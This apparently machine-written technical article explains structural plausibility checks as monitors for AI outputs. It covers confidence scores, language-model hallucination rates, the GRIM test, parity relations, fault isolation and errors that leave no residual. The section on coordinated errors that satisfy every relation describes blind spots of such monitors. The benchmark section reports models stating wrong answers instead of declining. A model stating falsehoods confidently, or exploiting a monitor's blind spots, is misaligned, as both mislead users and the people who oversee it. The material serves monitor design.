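# Structural plausibility checks as a monitor for anomalous AI outputs

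## What a plausibility check is and why confidence is not enough

A structural plausibility check tests whether the output of an artificial intelligence (AI) system satisfies a relation that any correct output would satisfy. Suppose a car's vision system reports a pedestrian 40 metres ahead, then 15 metres ahead a tenth of a second later. For both reports to be correct, the gap would have to close at 250 metres per second, which is impossible for a car and a pedestrian. At least one report is therefore wrong, and an observer can tell this without knowing where the pedestrian is.

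Relations like this come from conservation laws in physics, from geometry, from logic, or from the order in which events normally happen. Engineers have used them for decades to find faulty sensors in aircraft and chemical plants. People also apply them by judgement, as the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov did in 1983 when he dismissed a satellite warning of five American missiles, partly because a real first strike would have involved far more. A test based on such relations does not use an AI system's own confidence, so it may catch a *confident error*, which is a wrong output that the system assigns high confidence or states without reservation.

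The relation is a *structural expectation*, and it has to come from a source other than the system being checked. *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (Wörmann, Bogdoll and colleagues, 2022) lists some possible sources: basic laws of physics, logical databases of facts, common behaviour in certain scenarios, and counterexamples. A *plausibility check* tests one output against one such expectation. The *monitor* is the component that runs the checks while the system is in use and raises the alarm.

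Safety engineers have long used monitors of this kind, under names such as "safety bag", "checker" and "guardian agent". *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, describes them as components that look for violations of specific safety properties and trigger a corrective action. Designers keep them simple to make them reliable. A traditional monitor might compare a robot's braking distance with the reported distance to the nearest obstacle, but it assumes that the reported distance is correct. When a neural network supplies that distance, it may be wrong, and a plausibility check is one way to test it.

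### Why a confidence score cannot expose a confident error

An alternative is to let the system flag its own doubtful outputs, using the number that many systems already attach to each one. A classifier, which is a model that sorts inputs into categories, computes a raw score for every category and converts the scores into shares that add up to one. The usual formula, softmax, raises the constant *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results. Raw scores of 10 for "car", 4 for "bicycle" and 2 for "pedestrian" become 99.7%, 0.2% and less than 0.1%.

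The 99.7% shows how far one score exceeds the others, not how likely the answer is to be right. Ferreira and colleagues describe softmax as merely a normalization technique that often yields overconfident predictions. Their example is a model trained to label street scenes from a dataset with no category for dogs. When a dog crosses the road, the model has no correct label to give it. The shares still add up to one, and the formula allows most of that total to go to a single wrong label.

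Suppose the confidence scores were calibrated, meaning that outputs marked 99% were right 99 times in 100. Out of 10,000 such outputs, 100 would be wrong, and they would have the same score as the 9,900 correct ones. A monitor that used only the score would have to stop all 10,000 or let them all through. Calibration is useful for estimating the error rate within a group of outputs, but the monitor needs further information to identify which outputs are wrong.

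Some measures of uncertainty are richer than softmax. One popular method, Monte Carlo dropout, runs the same input through a network many times with different parts switched off at random, and treats disagreement among the runs as uncertainty. Ferreira and colleagues grant that, in theory, a good monitor would need only a clear understanding of the model's uncertainty. They report that, in practice, methods with provable accuracy are too slow for real-time use, and the approximations either still require too much computation or are not reliable enough for safety-critical systems. They add that this could change soon.

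The theoretical concession holds only if "uncertainty" covers what a model has learned wrongly as well as what it has learned weakly. A network that has learned a false pattern from thousands of training examples may well give the same wrong answer on every run.

Confidence is still useful. Many errors come with low confidence, and a cut-off on the score catches those easily, but it misses the errors made with high confidence.

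### How often language models answer wrongly instead of declining

A chatbot usually gives only a sentence, with no number, so the second half of the definition, an error stated without reservation, matters more for language models. Artificial Analysis, an independent AI testing firm, measures something close to this with its AA-Omniscience benchmark. According to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the current version has 3,000 open-answer questions, which models may answer or decline without using tools such as web search. The "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions the model did not answer correctly. A model that always guesses scores 100%, and one that declines whenever it does not know scores zero.

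In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put the rate at 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. So among three of the strongest model families, OpenAI's and Anthropic's guess on at least half of the questions they cannot get right, while Google's mostly declines to answer.

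The problem has not steadily faded as models improve. When the benchmark was new, *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that the two models with the highest accuracy, Grok 4 and GPT-5, had rates of 64% and 81%. Artificial Analysis (2026) then recorded a steep fall among OpenAI's models in September 2026, from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. Two months later, GPT-6.2 Astra's rate was eight points higher than GPT-6 Astra's. Artificial Analysis revised the benchmark in between, so small differences mean little. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of all the questions correctly, compared with 48% for Argon, but it also guessed more.

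The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, not among all its answers. For Carbon, 11% of the 42% it did not get right comes to under 5% of all questions, or about 7% of the answers it gave. The corresponding figures for Claude Opus 5.5 have to be inferred from a combined index, also published by Artificial Analysis, that rewards correct answers, penalizes wrong ones and ignores refusals. If the index is the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong, which fits the published numbers for both Gemini models, then Opus's score of 48 implies about 65% correct and 17% wrong. By that estimate, Opus answered more questions correctly than Carbon, but roughly one in five of the answers it gave was false.

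Argon's 4% is evidence that a model can avoid most such errors by judging what it does not know, although Argon declined about half the questions. Its self-assessment still missed about 60 wrong answers in 3,000 questions. All of these figures record whether a model answered, not how sure it sounded, so some of the guesses may have been hedged. The figures also show that confident errors are common, but not that plausibility checks would catch them. For example, a wrong year of birth in the right century violates no law of physics or logic.

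### A worked example: the GRIM test

Nick Brown and James Heathers devised a plausibility check for published psychology papers that needs only multiplication and division. They named it GRIM, for "granularity-related inconsistency of means". Suppose 28 people answer a question in whole numbers from 1 to 7, and a paper gives their mean answer as 5.19. The 28 answers must add up to a whole number. A sum of 145 gives a mean that rounds to 5.18, and a sum of 146 gives one that rounds to 5.21, so no set of answers could produce a mean of 5.19.

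Possible means of 28 answers lie 1/28 apart, or about 0.036, so they round to 28 different two-decimal endings. The other 72 of the 100 endings from .00 to .99 are impossible. If an error puts a random ending on the mean, the test catches it 72% of the time. This percentage is the test's *detection power*, the share of wrong outputs it flags.

The test's power drops by one percentage point with each additional person. It is 50% with 50 answers and 10% with 90. From 100 answers on, every two-decimal ending is possible, so the test catches nothing. Reporting the mean to three decimals raises that limit to 1,000 answers. If the mean covers several questions, fewer people are needed to reach the limit. For example, 28 people who each answer four questions give 112 whole numbers, so the test can't catch an error in their two-decimal mean.

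The 72% figure also assumes that the error makes the decimals random. A paper that prints 4.18 instead of 5.18 passes the check because the decimals are unchanged. An alarm also doesn't show which number is wrong. If one of the 28 people skipped the question, the 27 answers could have summed to 140, which gives a mean that rounds to 5.19, so the error would be in the reported number of answers, not the mean.

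GRIM does not depend on who or what produced the mean. If an AI system summarizing the survey reported 5.19, the test would be equally likely to catch it whether the system stated the number confidently or tentatively.

### Form, structure and truth

People often conflate three kinds of check that differ considerably in what they require and in how much evidence a pass provides. Suppose a language model reads a scanned invoice and returns the amounts as JSON, a standard text format for data.

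When a model transcribes a paper invoice as JSON, a form check confirms that the JSON is valid, every amount is a number and no field is missing. A structure check confirms that the items add up to the total. Items of 40, 35 and 25 with a total of 110 would pass the form check but fail the structure check. A check against the true answer compares the amounts with the paper invoice. Of the three, only this check would catch the error if the model misread an item of 25 as 35 and the total of 100 as 110, because the output would still be valid in form and add up correctly.

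Only the last comparison, against a known right answer, can confirm that an output is right. AA-Omniscience works that way because a benchmark comes with its answers, but a system in ordinary use generally has none to check against. Checks of form are available almost everywhere and are well worth running, but a fluent model can pass them while getting every fact wrong. A monitor can also test the structure of an output's content without knowing the answer. A violation means that something is wrong, provided the structural expectation itself holds, but an output that meets the expectation may still be wrong.

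Out-of-distribution detection, by contrast, examines the input and raises an alarm when an image or text looks unlike the model's training data. Ferreira and colleagues point out that some unfamiliar inputs are safe and some familiar ones are dangerous.

### From expectation to response

A monitor built on plausibility checks goes through four steps, and GRIM has all of them in miniature.

The first is the expectation, which someone has to state in quantities the monitor can observe. For GRIM, the expectation is that the mean times the number of answers should be a whole number. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of an industrial robot that must not collide with a human. No sensor measures this objective directly, so engineers compare the braking distance with the distance to any obstacle that a laser detects. Camera images make the translation much harder, because no simple rule about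 pixel values identifies a pedestrian. Designers then have to state the requirement in terms of the model itself, for example its outputs, and they have to start again for each task, which takes considerable expert effort. The survey finds that methods that build such domain knowledge into the model are effective, but that they seem to produce more false alarms than general-purpose methods.

The next step is to compute the *residual*, a number that measures how far the output departs from the expectation and stays near zero when nothing is wrong. Engineers often obtain it from an equation among reported quantities, which they call a parity relation. Multiplying 5.19 by 28 gives 145.32. The nearest whole number is 145, so the residual is 0.32. A reported mean of 5.18 would give 145.04, with a residual of 0.04.

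A residual of 0.04 is acceptable and one of 0.32 is not because rounding alone can shift a two-decimal mean by up to 0.005, and 28 times 0.005 is 0.14. This is the *threshold*, the size of residual above which the monitor raises an alarm. A mean of 5.21 leaves a residual of 0.12 and passes. This threshold also keeps the *false alarm rate*, the share of correct outputs on which the monitor raises an alarm, at zero, as long as the count is right and the mean was rounded correctly. GRIM is unusual in having an exact bound on how far a correct output can stray, which few expectations about a street scene or a paragraph of prose have.

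The last step is the response. A journal editor who finds an impossible mean can ask for the data and wait. A car can't wait, and the right action depends on what is in front of it. In the survey's example of an emergency braking system, the car should stop for a pedestrian but only slow slightly for a moving vehicle, because a car that stopped for every object it sensed would hardly be usable.

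## Turning an expectation into a residual

GRIM requires one fact about whole numbers and one multiplication. A faulty sensor on a moving aircraft is harder to detect, because nobody knows the true speed and heading, and both keep changing. Engineers in aircraft control and navigation developed a general method for this in the 1970s. Nyberg (1997), in *Parity Functions as Universal Residual Generators and Tool for Fault Detectability Analysis*, credits Potter and Suman with defining the parity relation in 1977 for readings taken at a single instant. Edward Chow and Alan Willsky later extended it to readings taken at different times.

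Chow and Willsky (1984), in *Analytical redundancy and the design of robust failure detection systems*, split detection into two stages. The first, residual generation, turns raw readings into residuals. In the second, decision making, the system checks whether the residuals are large enough, or have stayed large for long enough, to justify an alarm. The split lets engineers deal with one difficulty at a time. An inaccurate model of the aircraft's behavior distorts the residuals, so engineers address it in the first stage. They balance the speed of an alarm against its reliability when they set the threshold in the second stage.

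### Two routes to one quantity

One way to check a sensor is to install another of the same kind and subtract one reading from the other. With three sensors, a majority vote also shows which one has failed. But every extra sensor adds weight and cost, and the equations of motion can often provide the same check. *Analytical redundancy* means that a quantity can be obtained in two ways because known equations link it to others.

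*Failure Detection System Design Methodology* (Chow, 1980) uses speed and acceleration as an example. An aircraft's speed now should equal its speed a moment ago plus its acceleration multiplied by the time between the readings. If it was flying at 200 metres per second and accelerating at 2 metres per second squared, the speed sensor should read 201 half a second later. A reading of 206 leaves a residual of 5, which means that either the speed sensor or the accelerometer is wrong. The monitor can detect this even though the two instruments measure different things.

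This is temporal redundancy, which links readings from different times, whereas direct redundancy links readings from the same instant. For example, three accelerometers pointing in different directions are enough to determine an acceleration in space, so a fourth has to agree with them. Temporal redundancy needs fewer sensors and also covers the controls, since a commanded engine force should produce a predictable change in speed. However, it requires a model of how the aircraft moves, and that model may be inaccurate.

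### The parity relation in matrix form

Suppose two pipes carry water into a junction and one carries it out. If nothing leaks or accumulates, the flows satisfy F1 + F2 = F3. The true flows are 10, 5 and 15 litres per second, but an AI model reports 10, 5 and 18.

For relations that involve only sums and fixed multiples, engineers write the reports as

y = Hx + f + ε

Here x stands for the unknown true quantities and y for the reports. The matrix H converts the true quantities into the reports a perfect system would give. The fault f is the error the monitor is meant to detect, and ε is ordinary noise. *Simultaneous Fault Isolation of Redundant Inertial Sensors* (Yang and Shim, 2005) uses this form for accelerometers and gyroscopes.

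In the pipe example, F1 and F2 determine everything, so x is (10, 5). H has one row per report: (1, 0) for F1, (0, 1) for F2 and (1, 1) for F3, which is their sum. The next step is to find a matrix V for which VH = 0. Multiplying the reports by V then gives

r = Vy = VHx + Vf + Vε = Vf + Vε

The true flows cancel, so the residual depends only on the fault and the noise. The monitor can therefore measure the effect of an error without needing the right answer.

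For the junction, V is the single row (1, 1, −1). Multiplying it by the first column of H gives 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and multiplying it by the second gives 0 + 1 − 1 = 0. Multiplying it by the reports gives the residual, 10 + 5 − 18 = −3. The fault is (0, 0, 3), and V times the fault is also −3. With a little noise and no fault, the reports might be 10.1, 4.9 and 15.2, which give a residual of −0.2.

The number of independent relations equals the number of reports minus the number of independent unknowns, which is 3 − 2 = 1 here. A model that reported only F1 and F2 would leave nothing to check, because any pair of inflows could be true. Yang and Shim's problem has three unknowns, the components of an acceleration or a rotation, so *n* sensors give *n* − 3 relations. Engineers call the list of residuals the parity vector, and they call the space of its possible values the parity space.

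### Which value is wrong

A residual of −3 does not show that F3 is the wrong report. The residual would be the same if the true flows were 13, 5 and 18, with F1 reported 3 too low, or if they were 10, 8 and 18, or 11, 6 and 17. Working out which value is wrong is called *isolation*, and it requires at least one more relation that involves a different set of values.

Suppose the outgoing pipe splits in two, so that F3 = F4 + F5, and the model correctly reports 9 and 6 for the branches. The new relation leaves a residual of 18 − 9 − 6 = 3. Each single error now produces its own pattern, apart from two pairs that look alike:

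| Report that is 3 too high | F1 + F2 − F3 | F3 − F4 − F5 |
|---|---|---|
| F1 or F2 | 3 | 0 |
| F3 | −3 | 3 |
| F4 or F5 | 0 | −3 |

If only one report is wrong, the pattern of −3 and 3 identifies F3. It also gives the size of the error, so the monitor could correct 18 to 15. An error in F1 can't be distinguished from an error in F2, because F1 and F2 enter both relations in the same way. To tell them apart, the monitor would need a relation that includes only one of them, such as a comparison with a second meter on the first pipe.

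Chow describes the general rule as a form of voting. The faulty component appears in every violated relation and in none of those that still hold. A finer method also uses the ratio between the residuals. An error in a given sensor pushes the parity vector along a fixed direction, whatever its size, so two residuals can in principle distinguish many sensors, provided that each has its own direction. (This is exact for direct redundancy. With readings from several times, the error can spread over a plane or a larger space.)

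This diagnosis depends on the assumption of a single error. If the true flows were 13, 5, 18, 12 and 6, the reports of F1 and F4 would both be 3 too low. The residuals would again be −3 and 3, and the monitor would wrongly flag F3.

Yang and Shim address this by leaving out sensors and recomputing the residuals. In the pipe example, leaving out F3 combines the two relations into F1 + F2 = F4 + F5, which holds because both sides are 15. Leaving out F1 leaves the relation at the split violated. If leaving out one sensor makes the remaining values consistent, that sensor is the faulty one. For two simultaneous faults, the method leaves out pairs and needs at least seven sensors to measure three unknowns. In simulations with seven sensors and averages of 100 samples, the method almost never isolated the wrong sensors once the combined size of the two faults exceeded four standard deviations of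 the noise.

### Predicting the next reading

When a relation spans time, the designer can choose how much of the past to use. If a car is travelling at a steady 20 metres per second and its speed sensor suddenly starts reading 3 metres per second too high, Chow's three ways of computing the residual behave differently.

Comparing each reading with the previous one gives a residual of 3 at the moment of failure and zero afterwards, since both readings then contain the same error. A monitor that misses the jump therefore can't detect the fault later from this comparison. Predicting the speed from the starting value and the accelerometer alone keeps the residual at 3 for as long as the fault lasts. But small accelerometer errors add up, and the prediction eventually drifts from the true speed even if both sensors are working properly.

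An *observer* predicts the next reading from a dynamic model, then corrects its running estimate by part of the difference between the predicted and actual readings. If it corrects by half the difference each time, the residuals after the failure are 3, 1.5, 0.75 and so on. The drift stays bounded, and the alarm has several steps in which to go off, but the residuals shrink as the observer adapts to the faulty sensor.

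For linear systems, Nyberg showed that every residual generator, including an observer-based one, contains a parity relation, with a filter that the designer can choose almost freely. *System representations in subspaces of finite-sample signals* (2026) gives the corresponding general formula for observers, r = R(My − Nu), where M and N are filters derived from the system's equations, u is the known control input, and R is a final stable filter that the designer chooses. Choosing an observer therefore changes how long a fault stays visible and how much noise gets through, but it adds no physical law that the parity relation lacked.

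A prediction can also come from a full simulation. *An Intelligent Fault Diagnosis Method for General Aviation Aircraft* (2026) pairs each simulated flight with a fault-free mirror that has the same starting conditions and random seed. The two flights are identical until the fault begins, so the residual contains only the effect of the fault. The study generated 80 pairs of 300-second flights for each type of fault. This is a good way to produce training data, but residuals from real flights would be less clean, because wind and modelling errors would make the aircraft diverge from its simulation before any component failed.

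### Fitting a parameter or learning the whole model

A monitor can estimate a physical constant from recent data and compare it with its normal value, instead of predicting a reading. In Chow's simple vehicle model, the next speed equals the present speed times a constant α, plus the effect of the engine. The constant reflects friction and drag. Suppose a coasting car normally keeps 98% of its speed from one step to the next, so α is 0.98. If the estimate from recent readings is 0.95, the residual is −0.03, and a dragging brake is a plausible cause.

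Parameter estimation is attractive when the fault is a gradual change inside the system, because the residual then has a physical meaning. But it needs informative data. When the car is standing still with the engine off, every value of α fits equally well. Requiring more detail about a fault can also rule out designs that would be adequate for detection. *Design of Linear Residual Generators for Combined Fault Detection and Estimation* (2025) shows that, for a class of observers, the conditions for existence are stricter when the residual must equal the size of the fault than when it must only differ from zero.

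All these methods assume that someone can write down the equations. When that takes too much work, engineers increasingly train a neural network on readings from normal operation. In *Data Driven Diagnosis for Large Cyber-Physical-Systems with Minimal Prior Information* (2025), a network reconstructs a window of sensor data, and the reconstruction error for each subsystem is its residual. The monitor might flag a subsystem when this error is more than two standard deviations above its average on normal data kept out of training. The only expectation is that the future will resemble the training period, so a harmless new way of operating the plant could also raise an alarm.

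*Data-Driven Sensor Fault Diagnosis with Proven Guarantees* (2025) trains a separate recurrent network (one with a memory of earlier inputs) for each sensor. Its designers had no recordings of real faults, so they added synthetic ones to healthy data. Each network learns to output the fault in its own sensor while limiting the influence of faults in the others, so isolating the faulty sensor is part of the training. The designers can generate as many synthetic faults as they like, but they have to guess what real faults will look like.

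An intermediate approach uses physics to determine which quantities can influence each other and neural networks to learn the exact relationships. *Isolation and Localization of Unknown Faults Using Neural Network-Based Residuals* (Jung, 2019) applied this to two simulated water tanks. When the first tank leaked, two of the seven residuals changed markedly. Only two equations contributed to both, one for the water level in that tank and one for the sensor on its outflow. This narrowed the fault to the right area, even though the networks had been trained only on fault-free data. A third residual should also have changed, but its network was probably too inaccurate to show it.

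More recent work gives a better idea of what such monitors miss. Mohammadi, Krysander and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Diagnosis of Industrial Systems*, predict each reading with several networks at once. Their monitor raises the threshold where the networks expect noisy readings, and it ignores the residual where the networks disagree, which suggests unfamiliar conditions. They compared this with a fixed threshold and no test for unfamiliar conditions:

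| System | False alarms, fixed threshold | False alarms, new method | Missed faults, fixed threshold | Missed faults, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two simulated tanks | 4.3% | 1.2% | 14.2% | 16.8% |
| Truck exhaust treatment | 15.0% | 3.7% | 36.5% | 50.9% |
| Petrol engine | 2.5% | 0.5% | 34.6% | 38.4% |

These are shares of individual samples, so a fault missed in one sample may still set off an alarm in the next. Even so, the monitor that raised fewer false alarms also missed more faults, and many more for the truck. This is partly because a real fault also creates unfamiliar conditions, and the monitor then discards the residual that would have revealed the fault.

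In the tank simulation, one residual kept raising alarms for a fault that should not have affected it. Mohammadi and colleagues attribute this to a network that had learned statistical correlations instead of the true dynamics. This may be worse for fault isolation than a missed fault, because the pattern of alarms then points to the wrong component.

### From sensor readings to AI outputs

In fault detection, "the model" means the equations that engineers trust, whereas in AI it usually means the system under suspicion. For a monitor of AI outputs, the AI system takes the place of the sensor, and its output is y. The true state of the world is x, and a confident error is one kind of fault f. The structural expectation takes the place of the engineers' model and supplies H. Any information the monitor gets independently, such as a car's own speed, can serve as the input u.

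Many kinds of expectation can fill that role:

| Kind | Output | Residual |
|---|---|---|
| Conservation | A chemistry model predicts 12 grams of products from 10 grams of ingredients in a sealed flask | 2 grams |
| Geometry | A vision system measures the angles of a flat triangular plot as 50, 60 and 80 degrees | 10 degrees |
| Motion limits | A tracking system moves a cyclist 12 metres in 0.2 seconds, or 60 metres per second, against a limit of 25 | 35 metres per second |
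| Logic | A chatbot states that Ann is older than Ben, Ben is older than Cal, and Cal is older than Ann | At least one false statement |
| Scale | An assistant puts a household's daily water use at 200,000 litres, when 2,000 would be high | A factor of 100 |
| Order of events | A summary of hospital records dates a patient's discharge before the admission | 2 days |

Only the conservation and geometry examples are equations like F1 + F2 = F3. Motion, scale and the order of events set limits, so the residual is the amount by which the output exceeds the limit, or zero if it doesn't. Limits are therefore much weaker checks than equations. For example, a tracking system could misplace the cyclist by two metres without producing a nonzero residual. A contradiction in logic has no natural size, but a monitor can count how many statements would have to change to remove it.

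The rule about counting reports and unknowns also applies here. A classifier that returns only the word "truck" gives the monitor nothing to compare. If the system also reports that the object is 40 metres away and fills an angle of 0.02 radians from top to bottom, the object would be about 0.8 metres tall. That is far too small for a truck, so the label, the distance or the angle must be wrong. A designer can often create this redundancy by asking the AI system for more than the task requires.

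Some of the engineering results transfer less well to AI systems. Yang and Shim could average 100 samples because a broken sensor tends to stay broken, whereas a vision system may be wrong in one frame and right in the next. Isolating the faulty value usually relies on most of the other values being correct. That assumption is reasonable for sensors in separate housings, but an AI system may derive all its values from one reading of one image, so one error can distort several of them together. An alarm would still be good evidence that something is wrong, but weaker evidence about which value is wrong.

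### When the expectation itself is inaccurate

Suppose the pipe junction loses an unknown share of its water, up to 10%. With inflows of 10 and 5, the true outflow lies between 13.5 and 15. A monitor that expects F1 + F2 = F3 will find a residual of up to 1.5 even when every report is correct. Engineers call this model mismatch, and they call a design that limits its effects *robust*. Raising the threshold above 1.5 would prevent these false alarms, but it would also hide real errors of that size.

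Chow and Willsky argue for fixing the problem where it arises, in the relations that produce the residuals, partly by choosing relations that engineers know well. For example, an aircraft's speed and acceleration are linked in two ways. Acceleration is by definition the rate at which speed changes, so this link always holds. Acceleration also depends on speed through aerodynamic forces, but engineers know that relationship only from measurements, and their model of it can be rather inaccurate. Chow explains that errors in this model affect residuals that use it, but not residuals that use the definition.

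The other part is mathematical. If no relation holds exactly, the designer can choose the coefficients that minimize the worst-case residual. For the leaking junction, suppose the residual is c(F1 + F2) − F3. With c = 1, it can reach 1.5 without any error. With c = 0.95, the expected outflow is 14.25, and the residual stays between −0.75 and 0.75 whatever the leak. If the model then reports F3 as 3 too high, the residual lies between −3.75 and −2.25, well outside the normal range. A small drawback is that a junction with no leak now has a residual of −0.75.

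Chow and Willsky's general version is a *minimax* problem. For each set of coefficients, the designer finds the failure-free conditions under which the average squared residual is largest, then picks the coefficients that make this maximum smallest. The calculation accounts for both noise and uncertainty about the system. It also requires at least one coefficient on the sensor readings to be nonzero, because a residual that is always zero would avoid false alarms but couldn't detect a failure.

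A relation whose residual is small in normal operation may also respond weakly to the fault. Chow therefore divides the effect of a fault on the residual by the residual's typical size without one. In a numerical example with three sensors, this ratio for an error in the second sensor was 0.93 per unit of error with one relation and 0.50 with another. When Chow doubled the noise variance of two sensors, the ratios became 0.69 and 0.79, so the second relation was now better. A monitor may therefore need different relations when conditions change.

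The minimax calculation is difficult and does not easily rank the available relations. *Redundancy Relations and Robust Failure Detection* (Chow, Lou and colleagues, 1984) proposed a simpler procedure. The designer picks a limited number of plausible versions of the system, such as junctions with leaks of 0%, 5% and 10%, and works out which combinations of readings each version allows. A standard matrix calculation, the singular value decomposition, then finds the relations that come closest to holding for all the versions and orders them from most to least robust. The idea grew out of flight tests on the F-8, an experimental aircraft with digital controls, where engineers had examined the reliability of each relation separately. Chow and colleagues considered that project by far the most successful application of analytical redundancy up to then.

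Expectations about AI outputs can be ranked in the same way, at least informally. The mass balance of a sealed flask is as dependable as the definition of acceleration. The limit on a household's water use is closer to the aerodynamic model. It holds for most homes, but a burst pipe could push use above it even though the assistant's figure was correct. Chow and colleagues add that a less robust relation may still be worth keeping if it responds very strongly to one particular failure. A limit on water use would be a poor test of most household figures, but it might be the only available check that catches an assistant confusing cubic metres with litres.

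## Errors that leave no residual

In the earlier pipe network, F1 + F2 = F3 and F3 = F4 + F5. The true flows are 10, 5, 15, 9 and 6 litres per second, but an AI model outputs 13, 5, 18, 12 and 6. Three of the five values are wrong by at least 20%, but both residuals are zero because 13 + 5 = 18 and 18 = 12 + 6. This is an *undetectable error*, an error that satisfies every expectation the monitor tests. Lowering the threshold doesn't help, because a monitor that raised an alarm at a residual of zero would also raise one for every correct output.

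### A correct description of the wrong situation

Leaving out noise, the reports are y = Hx + f, and the designer has chosen V so that VH = 0. Suppose the fault has the form f = Hc, where c is any list of numbers. Then

Vf = VHc = 0

and the residual vanishes however large c is. The reports are now y = Hx + Hc = H(x + c), which is what a perfect system would report if the true state were x + c. So an undetectable error amounts to a correct description of a situation that could have occurred but didn't. Here it describes a network in which an extra 3 litres per second enter through the first pipe and leave through the fourth.

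With five reports and two independent relations, there are 5 − 2 = 3 independent ways to change the reports without violating either relation. They correspond to extra water along the routes F1–F3–F4, F2–F3–F4 and F1–F3–F5. Every undetectable error in this network is a combination of these. For example, reporting F1 as 2 too high and F2 as 2 too low is twice the F1–F3–F4 route minus twice the F2–F3–F4 route. Each further independent relation would reduce the number of independent undetectable errors by one, but five independent relations in total would fix all the flows in advance, so the model would have nothing to report.

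An error in a single pipe always violates at least one relation, and random errors across several pipes almost never cancel exactly. The danger is coordinated errors, which can satisfy every relation. If a vision system judges everything to be 10% larger and 10% farther away than it is, its lengths keep their proportions and the angles of its triangles still add up to 180 degrees. A coordinated error can also form a complete, coherent scenario, as in 1979, when American warning computers presented exercise data as a real Soviet attack.

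Most errors are partly visible. *Cross-Layered Distributed Data-driven Framework For Enhanced Smart Grid Cyber-Physical Security* (2021) splits any measurement error into a detectable component, which forms the residual, and an undetectable one. Suppose only F3 is wrong, at 18 instead of 15, and all five meters are equally reliable. The split is then:

| | F1 | F2 | F3 | F4 | F5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
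| Detectable component | −0.75 | −0.75 | 1.5 | −0.75 | −0.75 |
| Undetectable component | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

A monitor might subtract the detectable component to repair the reports. This would give 10.75, 5.75, 16.5, 9.75 and 6.75, which balance exactly. The error in F3 would be halved, but all five values would now be wrong, and there would be no residual to show it. Chemical engineers call this kind of adjustment data reconciliation. Greg Stanley and Associates' *A Guide to Data Reconciliation* advises finding large errors before adjusting the values, because otherwise the adjusted values could be worse than the raw ones.

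Computing the residual differently would not help either. Nyberg showed that, for linear systems, whether a fault can be detected depends on the system and not on the residual generator. One example is an inverted pendulum, a rod balanced on a moving cart. Earlier work had found that monitors of one design could not produce a lasting residual for a constant error in the first of three sensors, the one measuring the cart's position. That work left open whether any other design could, and Nyberg proved that none can. The equations of motion are the same wherever the cart stands, so a monitor can register the jump when the fault begins, but afterwards the readings fit a pendulum balanced slightly farther along the track. Similarly, a tracking system that places a cyclist two metres too far to the left from the first frame onwards would pass every test of speed and acceleration.

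### Finding out where a residual is possible

Engineers can often work out which faults are undetectable before they know any numerical values, using *structural analysis*, which records only which unknown quantities appear in which equations. The engineer draws a graph with one dot for each equation and one for each unknown, and joins each equation to the unknowns it contains. The engineer then matches each unknown with a different equation that could be used to compute it. If an equation is left over and all its unknowns can be computed from the other equations, the monitor can use it as a test.

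The Dulmage–Mendelsohn decomposition, a standard procedure, divides the graph into three parts. The underdetermined part has more unknowns than equations, so some unknowns can't be computed. The just-determined part has as many equations as unknowns, which is enough to compute everything but leaves no equation for testing. The overdetermined part has more equations than unknowns. A fault is *structurally detectable* only if it enters an equation in the overdetermined part, because only that part has spare equations (Zogopoulos Papaliakos and Kyriakopoulos, 2017, *On the Selection of Calculable Residual Generators for UAV Fault Diagnosis*).

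A single battery cell is a small enough system to work through by hand. Cheng, D'Arpino and Rizzoni (2020), in *Optimal Sensor Placement in Lithium-Ion Battery Pack for Fault Detection and Isolation*, describe it with four equations:

- The terminal voltage is the internal voltage minus the resistance times the current.
- The charge falls at a rate proportional to the current.
- The internal voltage depends on the charge.
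- The temperature rises with the heat from the current and falls with cooling.

There are five unknowns (terminal voltage, internal voltage, current, charge and temperature), so without sensors no fault is detectable. Each sensor adds an equation, which sets its reading equal to the true value, but it also adds a possible fault of its own. Applying the decomposition to different sets of sensors gives these results:

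| Sensors | Equations | Where a fault could leave a residual |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 5 | Nowhere |
| Current, measured twice | 6 | The two current sensors |
| Current and temperature | 6 | Both sensors and the temperature equation |
| Current and voltage | 6 | Both sensors and the three voltage and charge equations |
| Current, voltage and temperature | 7 | Everywhere |

Three of these sets have six equations for five unknowns, but they detect different faults. With current and voltage sensors, the monitor can compute the internal voltage, then the charge, and then the current that would explain how fast the charge is falling. It can compare that current with the sensor's reading. But the temperature appears only in the temperature equation. If the cooling fails, the monitor computes a wrong temperature and has nothing to compare it with.

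The output of an AI system can be divided in the same way. In the earlier invoice example, the items and their total belong to an overdetermined part. The supplier's name enters no relation, so checking the arithmetic will not show that it is wrong.

### Unknowns that absorb the error

In larger systems, a fault often goes undetected because an unmeasured quantity in the same equation can account for it. Dallabona, Blanke and colleagues (2023), in *Fault Diagnosis and Prognosis Capabilities for Wind Turbine Hydraulic Pitch Systems*, analysed the hydraulics that adjust the pitch of a wind turbine's blades. Friction in the three cylinders was the only kind of fault not structurally detectable. They rate it as highly severe because it can make a cylinder stick. Friction enters the same equation as the outside force on the cylinder, which no sensor measures, so extra friction can't be distinguished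 from a change in that force.

Duplicating the existing sensors would not solve this. Dallabona and colleagues found that six of the thirteen sensors were enough to detect and tell apart the same faults as the full set. A sensor for the outside force would make friction detectable, but the monitor could not then distinguish friction from a fault in the new sensor. Such sensors are also too expensive for real turbines.

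*Data Reconciliation and Gross Error Detection in Chemical Process Networks* (Tamhane and Mah, 1985) gives an example with ten measured and six unmeasured streams. One measured stream enters the plant at a unit where an unmeasured stream leaves the plant. The unmeasured outflow can account for any error in the measured inflow. Eliminating the unmeasured streams from the equations also removes this inflow, so no remaining balance tests it.

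Greg Stanley and Associates call a measurement redundant if it could still be estimated without its own sensor. A designer can apply this test to an AI output by hiding one value and asking whether the others determine or at least limit it. If they don't, checking how the values relate cannot reveal an error in the hidden one.

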